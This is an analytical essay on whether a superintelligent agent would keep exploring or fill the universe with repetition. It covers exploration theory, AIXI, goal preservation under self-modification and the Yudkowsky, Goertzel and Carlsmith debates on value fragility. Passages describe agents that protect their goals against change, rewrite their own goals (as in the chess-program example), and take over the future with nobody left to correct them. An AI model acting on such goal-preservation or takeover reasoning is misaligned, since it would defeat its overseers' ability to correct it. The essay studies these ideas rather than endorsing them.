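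An experiment tested the idea on a program facing 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and added one of two extra rewards for exploring. The first depended on how many different levers the program had tried so far. That number can't fall or go above 100, so the extra reward ran out and the program settled on the useful lever. The second rewarded variety in the last ten pulls. It never ran out, so the program kept leaving the useful lever to pull useless ones. The program collected more total reward, counting the extra, but did less of what the designers wanted. The agent that sits in front of a screen of static fails in the same way.

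A permanent taste for variety therefore hurt performance with the levers but helped greatly in the corridors, because the lever program could find the best behaviour and stay with it, while the forgetful bird could not. Singh and colleagues argue that rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged are of limited use to an agent that can't reach that behaviour anyway. The bird needed a reward that would change its behaviour for life.

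### Will any real agent be free of limits?

A defender of convergent curiosity can reply that no physical agent is unbounded. Even a galaxy-sized computer has finite memory, and it would soon be unable to work through everything it might learn and everything it might do as a result. If the conjecture by Sorg and colleagues applies only to agents without limits, it may not apply to any real agent.

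Some evidence from larger programs supports this reply. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained programs on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that a player without a push to explore may never score. One method gave the program a curiosity reward that faded to zero by the middle of training, after which only the game score counted. Performance started well, fell quickly as the reward approached zero and never recovered. The most successful method kept the curiosity reward until the end, but phased in a correction for cases where the reward would make a worse move look better than a good one. So even a program much more powerful than a bird on nine squares benefited from a lasting push to explore.

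Whether a limit matters depends on the task, though the reply is right that limits never disappear completely. The bird with 8 steps of foresight was a tiny program, but it was unbounded for its purposes. A superintelligence might likewise be unbounded at making paperclips and still be unable to solve every problem in mathematics.

The experiments also gave the agents very few ways to compensate for their limits. A bird on a grid can't notice that its memory is poor and decide to check the corridors in turn. Its designers could change its behaviour only through its reward, so exploring became something the bird wanted, where a person could have followed a rule. An agent that understood its own limits could adopt the rule "go where you haven't been lately", as a forgetful person makes a rule of checking the stove, and drop it after getting a better memory. Limits therefore give an agent good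 reason to explore by habit, even when it can't say what it expects to find, but they don't show that it must want exploration for its own sake.

The reply is stronger for agents in training, when they are weakest and their designers are shaping what they want. The methods that Forbes and colleagues tested are meant to push a weak agent to explore without affecting its final behaviour, and they are hard to get right. Some AIs may therefore plausibly come out of training with a real taste for novelty, and later become capable enough not to need it.

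### Would a curious agent keep its curiosity?

An AI that wants discoveries for their own sake and can rewrite its own goals should refuse to remove this want, because it can predict that it would make fewer discoveries without it. The same reasoning kept the cube-maker from adopting curiosity. Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would protect their goals for this reason.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument with a model in which every action both affects the world and selects the agent's goals for the next step. It concludes that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless exactly when the agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a similar result for an agent that changes itself only when the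 change brings a strict gain. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-rewriting program, also requires a proof that any rewrite is useful by the program's current goals.

Other designs are less stable. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug allowing it to replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. If it evaluates future outcomes by the goals it will have then, it will make the replacement and stop trying to win at chess. A curious agent built that way could make the same change and stop investigating.

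An agent that wants only knowledge may be less likely than other agents to tamper with its own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent that could do so. Tampering undermined the goals of the agents built to seek rewards, reach a target or make correct predictions, but the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected, presumably because an agent learns nothing from inputs it has written itself. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes such an agent mathematically, and its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. So a supremely capable agent could be motivated entirely by curiosity, though Orseau had to specify that goal.

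According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a rational agent that would otherwise protect its goals might change them if other agents could at least partly observe the change and would treat it better as a result. For example, other agents might refuse to trade with an AI that took apart everything it found interesting, until it could show that it had stopped wanting to. An incurious AI might likewise adopt curiosity to please curious partners. An agent that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its goals in either way.

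Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation, because a drive that wastes finite resources on useless puzzles leaves less for everything else the AI wants. They limit this claim to agents that don't otherwise prefer to pursue knowledge in an emotional way, which brings their view closer to the goal-preservation results than it first appears. They also point out that a drive is separate from the part of a mind that approves of it.

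People have some motives they would rather lose and others they want to keep. A smoker who wants to stop would gladly take a pill that removed the craving, but a mathematician who loves her subject would refuse one that made her indifferent to it, even if it would make her richer. The theorems describe agents whose wants all count in a single consistent measure, so curiosity, if it counts at all, is weighed in the agent's decisions. A trained AI's wants may be less consistent. If it values its curiosity when it considers what to become, it should keep it, though it might find more efficient ways to learn. If its curiosity is more like the smoker's craving, its other wants give it good reason to remove it.

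## Does new information stop being worth its cost?

An agent that explores only to serve its other goals should stop when learning more would hinder those goals more than help them. With the two-lever machine, that point came on the last pull. Tyler thinks an agent with a whole galaxy to work on would take an extremely long time to reach it. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that reaches it early.

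Their superintelligence wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. They chose cheesecake over titanium cubes as the example because nobody can work out the tastiest cheesecake in advance. The agent can rule out sugar cubes, which are clearly not cheesecake, but it has to make and taste the plausible candidates. It has a billion galaxies, and in its first million years it uses up one of them trying every plausible kind once. By then it expects almost no improvement from another trial, so it abruptly stops experimenting and turns the other galaxies into the tastiest kind it has found. It knows a human would get bored but doesn't care, and it eats that kind until the end of time.

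Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this agent wouldn't get stuck with primitive technology, because while using up its galaxy it would also have tried every technology with the slightest chance of helping. They call the example a simplification and expect real AIs to have far more complicated preferences. The example also assumes that one galaxy in a billion is enough, which depends on how much better the untried cheesecakes might be.

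### How much of the universe would exploring take?

An invented model shows how much the answer can vary. Suppose the agent has enough matter for N cheesecakes. It spends n of them on trials, which yield nothing except knowledge of how good each recipe is, and then makes the best recipe N − n times. It chooses n to maximise the total:

total value = (N − n) × expected quality of the best of n recipes

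Each extra trial costs one cheesecake of the best kind found so far. In return, it may improve all the cheesecakes still to come. The agent should therefore stop at about the point where

(N − n) × expected improvement from one more trial = quality of the best recipe so far

Suppose that quality has a ceiling of 1, and that a new recipe is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. The best of n recipes then scores n/(n + 1) on average, so one trial gives 0.5 and nine give 0.9. After n trials, the best recipe is about 1/n below the ceiling, and another trial closes about 1/n of that gap, an improvement of about 1/n². The agent breaks even when N/n² is about 1, so it should try about √N recipes. With a trillion cheesecakes, that means trying about a million recipes, which uses one-millionth of the supply and leaves the best recipe about one part in a million below the ceiling.

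Now suppose there is no ceiling, but each extra point of quality is harder to find by the same factor. Statisticians call this an exponential tail. If the average recipe scores 1, about 37% of recipes score above 1, 14% above 2 and 5% above 3. The best of n recipes scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n on average, which is close to ln n + 0.58, and another trial adds about 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

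(N − n)/n = ln n + 0.58, so the share explored is n/N = 1/(ln n + 1.58)

With a trillion cheesecakes, the agent should use about 39 billion of them (about 4%) for trials. The best recipe it finds will be about 25 times as good as an average one.

A few recipes might instead be far better than the rest. In a Pareto distribution with index 2, the chance of scoring above x is 1/x², so one recipe in 100 scores above 10 and one in 10,000 scores above 100. The best of n recipes then scores about 1.77 × √n. One more trial raises that score by a fraction of about 1/(2n), so the agent breaks even when (N − n)/(2n) = 1, which makes n a third of N, however large N is.

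| Quality of untried recipes | Average score of the best of n | Share explored if N is 100 | If N is a trillion | If N is a trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | n/(n + 1) | 9% | one in a million | one in a trillion |
| Exponential tail | ln n + 0.58 | 21% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Pareto tail, index 2 | 1.77 × √n | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A galaxy like ours holds roughly 10⁴¹ kilograms of ordinary matter, so a billion of them would make about 10⁵⁰ one-kilogram cheesecakes. If quality has a ceiling, the agent should use less than twice the mass of the Earth on trials. With the exponential tail it should use about nine million galaxies, and with the Pareto tail 333 million. The story's single galaxy is far too much if quality has a ceiling and far too little with either tail.

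In the model, the agent fixes the number of trials in advance, although a sensible agent would decide after each one whether to continue. Economists have long studied a version of that problem in which, as McMillan and Rothschild describe it, a searcher pays a fixed cost for each random draw, such as a job offer or a price quote, and then chooses whether to draw again. If the cheesecake-maker decides after each trial, it uses about 700,000 trials on average when there is a ceiling, and about 40% of its supply with the Pareto tail, because an unlucky searcher keeps going.

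Goals that depend on using matter or energy efficiently probably have ceilings. Once the cube-maker's cubes are as small as its definition allows and waste no atoms, it has nothing left to improve. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists limits that apply even to a superintelligence, including a minimum energy for erasing information and a maximum speed of computation. An agent that wanted as much computation as possible would run into them. Taste might have a ceiling too, if the agent's sense of taste has a maximum reading.

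Many human pursuits look more like the Pareto case. Most songs and inventions earn little, and a few earn fortunes. This may be partly why people find it natural that exploring should never end. But a limit on quality, even a high one, can drastically reduce how much exploration is worthwhile. If no recipe in the Pareto example could score above 1,000, about one trial in a million would reach that limit. An agent with a trillion cheesecakes should then make about 11 million trials, instead of the 333 billion it should make without the limit. A finite lump of matter is unlikely to be infinitely useful for any goal, so most goals probably have such a limit.

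Even without a limit, the Pareto agent uses two-thirds of its universe for copies. A heavier tail raises the share it explores, but that share stays below half as long as the average recipe score is finite. Only an agent with a different goal would use all its resources to explore. For example, an agent that cared only about the single best cheesecake it ever made would have no reason to make any recipe twice.

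### Good learners can stop too soon

In the model, a single trial reveals exactly how good a recipe is. Usually a trial gives only a hint, since a good lever can yield nothing and a bad one can yield a reward by luck. The statistician John Gittins found the best way to choose among such levers. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) describes his method, which calculates a number for each lever by considering that lever alone. Suppose the agent can switch at any time from the lever to a fixed reward per turn, which it then keeps for ever. The lever's Gittins index is the fixed reward at which the agent would be equally happy to switch at once or try the lever first. Always pulling the lever with the highest index brings the most reward on average, provided that the levers don't affect each other and that each later pull counts for a fixed fraction of the one before.

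*Gittens Index* (2019), a short reference page, reproduces some values from Gittins's 1979 paper for an agent that values each pull at 75% of the previous one. A lever with one win and one loss has an index of 0.6211, although it seems to pay only half the time. The extra 0.12 comes from the chance that the lever turns out to be good. If another lever always pays 0.6, the agent should try the uncertain one first. If it loses, the record becomes one win and two losses, the index falls to 0.4256, and the agent should switch permanently to the sure 0.6, because the record of a lever that nobody pulls can't change. If it wins and then loses, the record is two wins and two losses, the index is 0.5760, and the agent should also switch permanently.

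Suppose the uncertain lever actually pays nine times out of ten. The agent has a 10% chance of losing on its next pull, and a 9% chance of winning that pull and losing the one after. So there is at least a 19% chance that it will settle permanently on the worse lever, even though it has followed the best possible policy throughout.

Economists call this incomplete learning. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows that a shop choosing among a few prices, without knowing how customers will respond, may never learn which price is best even if it follows the best possible strategy. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows that under general conditions the agent's beliefs eventually settle, though not necessarily on the truth. Learning everything is best in only some of the cases it covers. *Incomplete Learning from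 Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) traces the problem to the discounting of future rewards in a more general setting. An agent that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present would have to see many more losses before it gave up.

### The ideal learner also gives up

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. It revises these weights with each observation and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it is useful for considering whether perfect reasoning would keep an agent exploring. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, explain that AIXI needs no bonus for novelty, because an action that usefully reduces its uncertainty already has a higher expected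 reward. They write that once AIXI is certain enough about its world, it "naturally stops exploring".

AIXI can become certain enough to stop exploring while it is still wrong. Hutter had conjectured that in any computable world it would eventually do as well, on average, as an agent that knew the truth. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The same holds for any agent that learns from fixed starting beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) attributes the failure to discounting, which makes the agent start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the bias in the agent's starting beliefs then lasts indefinitely.

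*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of an agent with two buttons. One gives half a point per press. The other either never gives any points or starts giving a full point per press at some unknown time. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the second button never giving points, and thinks it more likely to start early than late. It values each point 10% less than one received a step earlier.

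On a scale where earning a full point at every step is worth 1, never trying the second button is worth 0.5. Trying it once at the start is worth 0.5875, because there is a one-in-four chance that it already works. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever work falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should never press the button again. If the button starts working at step 1,000, the agent will get half the available points from then on.

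A more patient agent gives up later. If a point lost only a millionth of its value with each step of delay, then by the same reasoning the agent would give up for good after a failure at around the millionth step. An agent could therefore be perfectly rational, know an enormous amount, and still have overlooked something important.

### What it costs to be sure

Researchers have tried to repair AIXI by making it explore more than it would by its own calculation. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter survey several of these designs in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. BayesExp, for example, acts like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, then explores for a while. The threshold falls over time, so the agent goes after smaller and smaller discoveries.

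Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent called Inq that explores at random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more. They proved that in any computable world its performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up, provided that it doesn't become more and more farsighted. Since there is only a finite amount for Inq to learn, its probability of exploring approaches zero, though this needn't mean that it ever stops completely. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will never stop exploring, but it would explore only about 14 times in its first million steps and about 14 more times before its trillionth, so its behavior would look almost entirely repetitive.

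This kind of guarantee can also be fatal to the agent. Cohen and colleagues (2020) point out that it has to hold even in a world where the thousandth attempt at some strange action unlocks perfect rewards forever. Nothing the agent saw during the first 999 attempts could rule that world out, so it has to keep trying every action in every situation that recurs. If one action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

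Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring about its own destruction. They compare incapacitation to a psychiatric hospital taking away a patient's pens. The proof assumes that the world doesn't offer near-perfect rewards forever. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out every day.

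The theorem concerns an endless future and a guarantee that covers every computable world, which is more assurance than any practical agent needs. A superintelligence could also do much of its dangerous testing in simulations or on machines it could do without. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a trusted mentor choose its actions. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Still, they consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and an agent that wants to keep existing has reason to leave some questions unanswered.

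### Technological maturity

New technology may run out sooner than other kinds of knowledge. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that unless research effectively stops, a civilisation will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give it. He called this the Technological Completion Conjecture. He argued that the order of discovery hardly matters, because as general knowledge improves, even a neglected technology comes to need very little effort to develop. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers life at technological maturity, when this process is essentially complete and human effort no longer serves any practical purpose.

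Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop, however long anyone worked on it, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Research might also stop before it was complete, and incomplete learning is a specific reason to expect this. After a few discouraging experiments, a single powerful agent might rationally give up on a technology that would have worked, as the agent with two buttons did.

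If the conjecture is roughly right, a mature superintelligence already has the best engine, or one close enough, so it can't justify studying beetles on the grounds that they might inspire a better one. That removes most of the unforeseen practical benefits that make curiosity so useful to people.

But an agent that can build anything may still not know what is best to build. Suppose a cheesecake can include or leave out each of 100 ingredients. There are about 10³⁰ possible mixtures, and making one kilogram of each would take a little over half the mass of the Sun. With 200 ingredients, a billion galaxies would not contain enough matter to make a sample of every mixture. An agent that could bake any recipe perfectly would still have new ones to try, for as long as it expected the improvement to be worth the ingredients.

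### What could keep information valuable

The cheesecake-maker's tastes and materials never change, so it can rely on its best recipe forever. If they changed unpredictably, it would have to start again each time. If quality has a ceiling and something makes all earlier trials worthless every 10,000 cheesecakes, the agent should make about 99 trials in every 10,000, or 1%, however large its total supply. Only unpredictable changes have this effect, since an agent that knows when a star will burn out can plan for it without experimenting. Intelligent rivals are the most likely source of lasting surprises, and an agent that controlled everything within reach would have no rivals.

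Rare disasters are harder to rule out. If nothing of a certain kind has happened in ten billion years, an observer can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3 in ten billion. But a disaster with a yearly chance just under that limit would be almost certain to happen during the next 100 billion years. An agent planning on that scale therefore has reason to keep looking for dangers it has never seen, and to improve its theories of what could go wrong. Much of this work would be valuable but dull, such as running a network of identical detectors that check the same sky for trillions of years.

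The agent has more time to explore because its expansion into space takes so long. A billion galaxies occupy a region billions of light-years across, so ships would need billions of years to reach them all. The agent could keep running trials after the ships leave and signal the results to them, since a signal would overtake ships that travel slower than light. A million years of cheesecake research would be less than a thousandth of the journey. Some experiments need this time. Genewein and colleagues note that the physical world runs in real time, so an experiment that no computer can simulate accurately enough can't be sped up. But in the model, trials use up matter, and a longer journey doesn't reduce the amount they use. A longer future after the journey would justify more trials, but with a ceiling or an exponential tail they would take up a smaller share of the total.

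Doubt about its own goals could give an agent a much stronger reason to investigate. Suppose it thinks it should make either cubes or cheesecakes, that each is equally likely to be right, and that the wrong one is worthless. If it guesses, it can expect half the value it would get if it knew the answer, so it should be willing to use up to half its resources to find out. An AI that was unsure what its makers wanted would be in roughly this position, and might study them very closely. Its interest would end once it had its answer, though, and that might take only an afternoon. If no evidence or reasoning could settle the question, the agent would also have nothing to investigate, and might make some of each. It would explore longest if it could always make a little more progress on its doubts, as philosophers hope they are doing with ethics.

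## Could a superintelligence be content to repeat one pattern?

An agent that has stopped exploring still has resources, and how it uses them depends on what it wants. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with every human value except boredom. This mind finds the best experience it can and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. The experience may be wonderful, but the mind has no reason to ever switch to the second-best one.

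Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maker. It uses some of its resources to find better ways to harvest stars and make clips, and the rest to do the harvesting and making. It may not make its first clip until a long harvest is over. At every stage it uses the best method it has found so far, and as further research yields smaller improvements, it shifts resources from research to production. Yudkowsky wonders whether people grow more tolerant of repetition with age because they have less time left to use what they discover.

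The argument has three premises. First, every agent gains from some exploring, but it can explore by calculation and stop when it no longer gains. Second, novelty was originally a means to other ends, and evolution made humans want a steady supply of it for its own sake, so a mind with a different history may not want it. Third, a powerful enough agent gets the future it prefers, with nobody left to correct it. It follows that an agent could be extremely capable and still fill the universe with copies of one thing. Yudkowsky also concludes, much more broadly, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its values are inherited from ours reliably and in detail. He lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would be worst.

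The smaller conclusion refutes the claim that a superintelligence could not settle for repetition, because one coherent counterexample is enough. It doesn't show how often such minds would arise. Yudkowsky claims that the "vast majority" of possible expected utility maximisers (agents that pick whichever action has the best average outcome by their own scoring) would explore a limited amount and then repeat themselves. But most possible strings of letters are gibberish, and that doesn't help predict the next book a publisher will print. Similarly, the kinds of AI we get depend on which goals people would actually give them, on purpose or by accident. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't find the original example plausible. They argue that engineers who could install every human value except novelty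 would almost surely also be able to stop the AI from acting on its own before they had finished.

### The shape of the goal

Even an agent that never explores again need not make only one thing. Suppose it has 100 units of resources and wants three kinds of thing, worth 1, 0.9 and 0.8 per unit. If value adds up in a straight line, the thousandth item of a kind counts for as much as the first:

total value = 1 × x₁ + 0.9 × x₂ + 0.8 × x₃

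Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of resources the agent puts into each kind. Moving one unit from the second kind to the first raises the total by 0.1, so the agent keeps moving units until the first kind has all of them. An agent with 200 separate wants of this sort would also put all its resources into whichever gave the most value per unit, even if that one led by only a tenth of a percent, so an observer might think it wanted only one thing.

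The result changes if each kind has diminishing returns, so that the second sculpture adds less than the first. Let the value of each kind grow with the square root of the amount:

total value = 1 × √x₁ + 0.9 × √x₂ + 0.8 × √x₃

One more unit of a kind now adds that kind's worth divided by 2√x, where x is the amount of that kind the agent already has, so each extra unit adds less than the last. The agent does best when an extra unit would add the same value whichever kind it went to, which happens when the amount of each kind is proportional to the square of its worth. The squares are 1, 0.81 and 0.64, which add up to 2.45, so the shares are about 41%, 33% and 26%. A different curve would give a different split.

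| How the value of each kind grows with the amount x | Kind worth 1 | Kind worth 0.9 | Kind worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to x | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| x to the power 0.9 | 69 | 24 | 7 |
| Square root of x | 41 | 33 | 26 |
| Logarithm of x | 37 | 33 | 30 |

Diminishing returns lead an agent to divide its resources among the things it wants, but they don't make it seek novelty. An agent that wanted 200 things and had a billion galaxies could devote an average of five million galaxies to each and fill them with identical copies, without looking for anything new to want.

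To go on creating new things, the agent would need a goal that also values new kinds of things. Suppose the value of each kind is the square root of the resources spent on it. Spreading 100 units evenly over n kinds then gives n × √(100/n), which is 10 × √n. One kind yields 10, four kinds yield 20, and 100 kinds yield 100. Because its goal already rewards variety, this agent would keep inventing kinds for as long as each new one added more value than was lost by using resources to find it.

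Much then depends on what makes two things different in kind. If a new shade of pixel is enough, the agent can satisfy itself with a trillion video games that a person couldn't tell apart. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a conscious chess program that is content because every game brings new positions and opponents, until it gains access to its own code and sees the same sorting routine run over and over. He suggests that boredom should apply only to the middle levels of life, such as games, projects and works of art, and not to lower levels like breathing or higher ones like learning from evidence. A designer would have to build that boundary into the AI too.

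Appetites can also recover. One reader of the essay pointed out that strawberries regain their appeal if we eat them only every six months. Someone whose pleasure in every dish recovered fully in that time could rotate through about 180 dishes, one a day, forever without getting bored.

### What shape would a trained agent's goal have?

A real agent's wants probably wouldn't all have the same shape. Suppose an agent values sculptures with square-root returns and also has a faint liking for paperclips, worth one-thousandth per unit but in a straight line:

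total value = √(resources for sculptures) + 0.001 × (resources for paperclips)

The agent spends its first 250,000 units on sculptures, because until then another unit of sculpture adds more than 0.001, and it spends the rest on paperclips. Testers who gave it 1,000 units, or 100,000, would never see a paperclip. With a billion units, it would spend 99.975% of them on paperclips.

An agent with a large enough budget will therefore devote nearly all of it to the desire that can never be satisfied, however weak that desire was to start with. So tests on small budgets reveal little about what an AI would do with a galaxy's resources.

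Most animal appetites can be satisfied, because a body needs only so much water, salt and sleep. An AI has no such body, and when engineers reward it separately for each task it completes, ten tasks earn ten times as much as one. But an AI trained this way may come to want something other than the reward. People have some wants that can be satisfied and others that can't. Few would value a tenth car as much as their first, but someone who gives money to save lives may well think that ten lives matter ten times as much as one. An AI that picked up its values from human writing might have both kinds of want too. It seems a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that most trained agents would have at least one want that can't be satisfied. If that want were for something like "as many different stories as possible", the agent would produce variety on a huge scale.

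### Wouldn't it see that the goal is stupid?

In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI won't feel boredom by default, and that if it did, it would be bored by different things than we are. Their answer addresses a common intuition that a mind clever enough to rearrange galaxies would see that filling them with copies is pointless.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AI with human-level general intelligence, put the objection at more length in a 2012 exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel considered a machine whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, and called this goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that "stupid"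 normally means the opposite of "intelligent", but each of them had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and the machine would be extremely good at achieving this one. He thought such a machine was unlikely to change its goal, for the reasons Omohundro had given.

Muehlhauser is right that the machine wouldn't reject the goal just because humans find it silly. Like the cube-maker, it judges goals by what it already wants, which is Mickey Mice. But Goertzel also doubted that a real mind could work the way Muehlhauser described. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real intelligence must also rely on implicit processes that interact with the world in complicated ways, and its goals may drift as a result. He roughly defined a stupid goal as one that an intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could revise its goals based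 on experience. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid in this sense, and added that the Singularity Institute had no rigorous argument that such a machine was possible.

That definition makes it trivially true that superintelligences free to revise their goals would rarely have stupid ones. It remains open whether repetitive goals count as stupid, and drift alone gives no reason to think they do. A mind that drifted away from Mickey Mice could drift towards something just as monotonous, or become more attached to a single pattern over time.

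Bostrom formulated the orthogonality thesis, which Land rejects. Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares it to Hume's thesis that reason and morality are independent. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence that valued only calculating the digits of pi was possible, and probably easier to build than one that valued human welfare. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel objects that calculating pi needs no superintelligence, so a machine with that goal would probably end up pursuing something less idiotic. Muehlhauser answers that a machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis would simply be very good at solving it.

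One reader of the dialogue called pi a horrible example for Goertzel's purpose, because people who have no built-in goal concerning pi happily spend their lives on it. They invent faster algorithms, build special computers, look for patterns in the digits and write books about it. This shows that intelligent beings can devote themselves to one narrow subject, but it is weaker evidence that they could tolerate repetition, since these people enjoy pi because there is so much to do with it. An AI that wanted only digits would presumably find the most efficient computer for producing them and build as many copies as it could, so its computers would all be the same even though the digits never settle into a repeating cycle.

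Goertzel's later version of the argument is better. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, he points out that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about it. He argues that we should ask which goals real AIs are likely to have. People will build, teach and work alongside those AIs, so their goals won't be a random draw from all possible goals.

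This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's claim about the vast majority of possible agents, but it doesn't settle how real AIs will turn out. Goertzel himself expects their experiences to take them in directions that nobody now foresees. An AI taught by humans is more likely to have some wants we would recognise. But as with the paperclips and the sculptures, we might not be able to tell which want would take over while the AI has few resources.

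### Interesting means to a dull end

Some of Yudkowsky's critics accept that a superintelligence could have a repetitive goal but deny that the result would be dull. They argue that a paperclip maker would have to master fusion and space travel and learn to take planets apart. It might also study human history for clues about how other civilisations behave, and rehearse meetings with aliens. On this view, a biography of such an agent could be more interesting than any book a human has written.

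This must be partly right. In the cheesecake model, even an agent whose recipes could only get so good used more than the mass of the Earth on trials, vastly more than humans have put into research. Gathering resources could also take billions of years and raise new engineering problems along the way. A paperclip maker could therefore satisfy someone who only wants the future to contain more science than the past.

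But the interesting work is only a means to making clips, and the agent will stop doing it once it is no longer needed. Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maker that gradually does less thinking, and he would expect most of its matter and time to go to clips. The agent also has no reason to prefer an interesting route to a boring one. If it could skip the fusion research by copying a design from an abandoned alien library, it would.

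### Messy goals

Real AI systems are unlikely to want one simple thing. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, although their simplest examples involve cubes and cheesecake. In passages that Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they expect preferences to be complicated and "practically impossible to predict". Soares expects the first minds that humans build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate goal that the rest of the mind serves. Such a mind's behavior would depend on how it resolved its own conflicts.

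Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's useful habits might get tangled into its final preferences, as they did in humans. It might end up with something a little like curiosity and a concern for conservation, and people might be pleased to see both. They suggest that once it became a superintelligence, it might pursue its strange curiosity without being conscious, and keep a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. This future wouldn't be a single repeated pattern. A messy mind may well produce a messy world, which is one reason to doubt that paperclips are a good picture of what to expect. But if the AI resolved its conflicts by giving each want a fixed weight and adding them up, it would end up making only one product, like the agent with 200 wants.

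In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers the fear that AIs will be driven by a complicated mix of alien motives. He takes the concern seriously but worries about it less than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

### Do small mistakes ruin everything?

In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argues that a mind could share nearly all our values and still produce a worthless future. Carlsmith gives a formal argument for this in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), which he considers suggestive but not airtight. Two ways of scoring outcomes may agree on familiar cases but disagree across the far larger range of possibilities that a superintelligence would search for the highest score. The best outcome by the slightly wrong scoring might then be no better than a random one by the right scoring. Carlsmith says that anyone relying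 on this argument would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific kinds of small differences in values.

The same mistake in an agent's goals can be fatal or fairly minor, depending on how value grows with resources. Suppose an engineer correctly gives an agent wants for the three kinds of thing worth 1, 0.9 and 0.8, but accidentally adds a fourth, for paperclips, worth 1.01. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, the agent makes only paperclips, and the future is worth nothing by the engineer's standards. With square-root returns, the agent uses 29 of its 100 units on paperclips and still achieves 84% of the value the engineer could have had.

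Yudkowsky's examples are of a harsher type, because the missing values act less like items in a sum than like factors in a product:

total value = (quality of the experiences) × (whether anyone is conscious) × (how little they repeat)

If value is a product of several factors, it is zero whenever any one of them is zero. Anyone who thinks variety is such a factor should agree with Yudkowsky that a mind without boredom would destroy everything of value. But if a trillion replays of a marvellous day are worth a great deal, and variety would add a little more, then he exaggerates.

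Carlsmith has friends in the second group. They endorse repeating the best experience forever, or living inside a machine that supplies perfect experiences. If they still did so after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's reasoning they would be "effectively, paperclippers relative to him". Carlsmith isn't sure that humans would converge on the same values with enough reflection, but he expects that a great many of them would do far better than paperclips if they had the universe to themselves. If differences in values that large would still preserve most of the value, smaller differences needn't destroy it, and the same might be true of some AIs.

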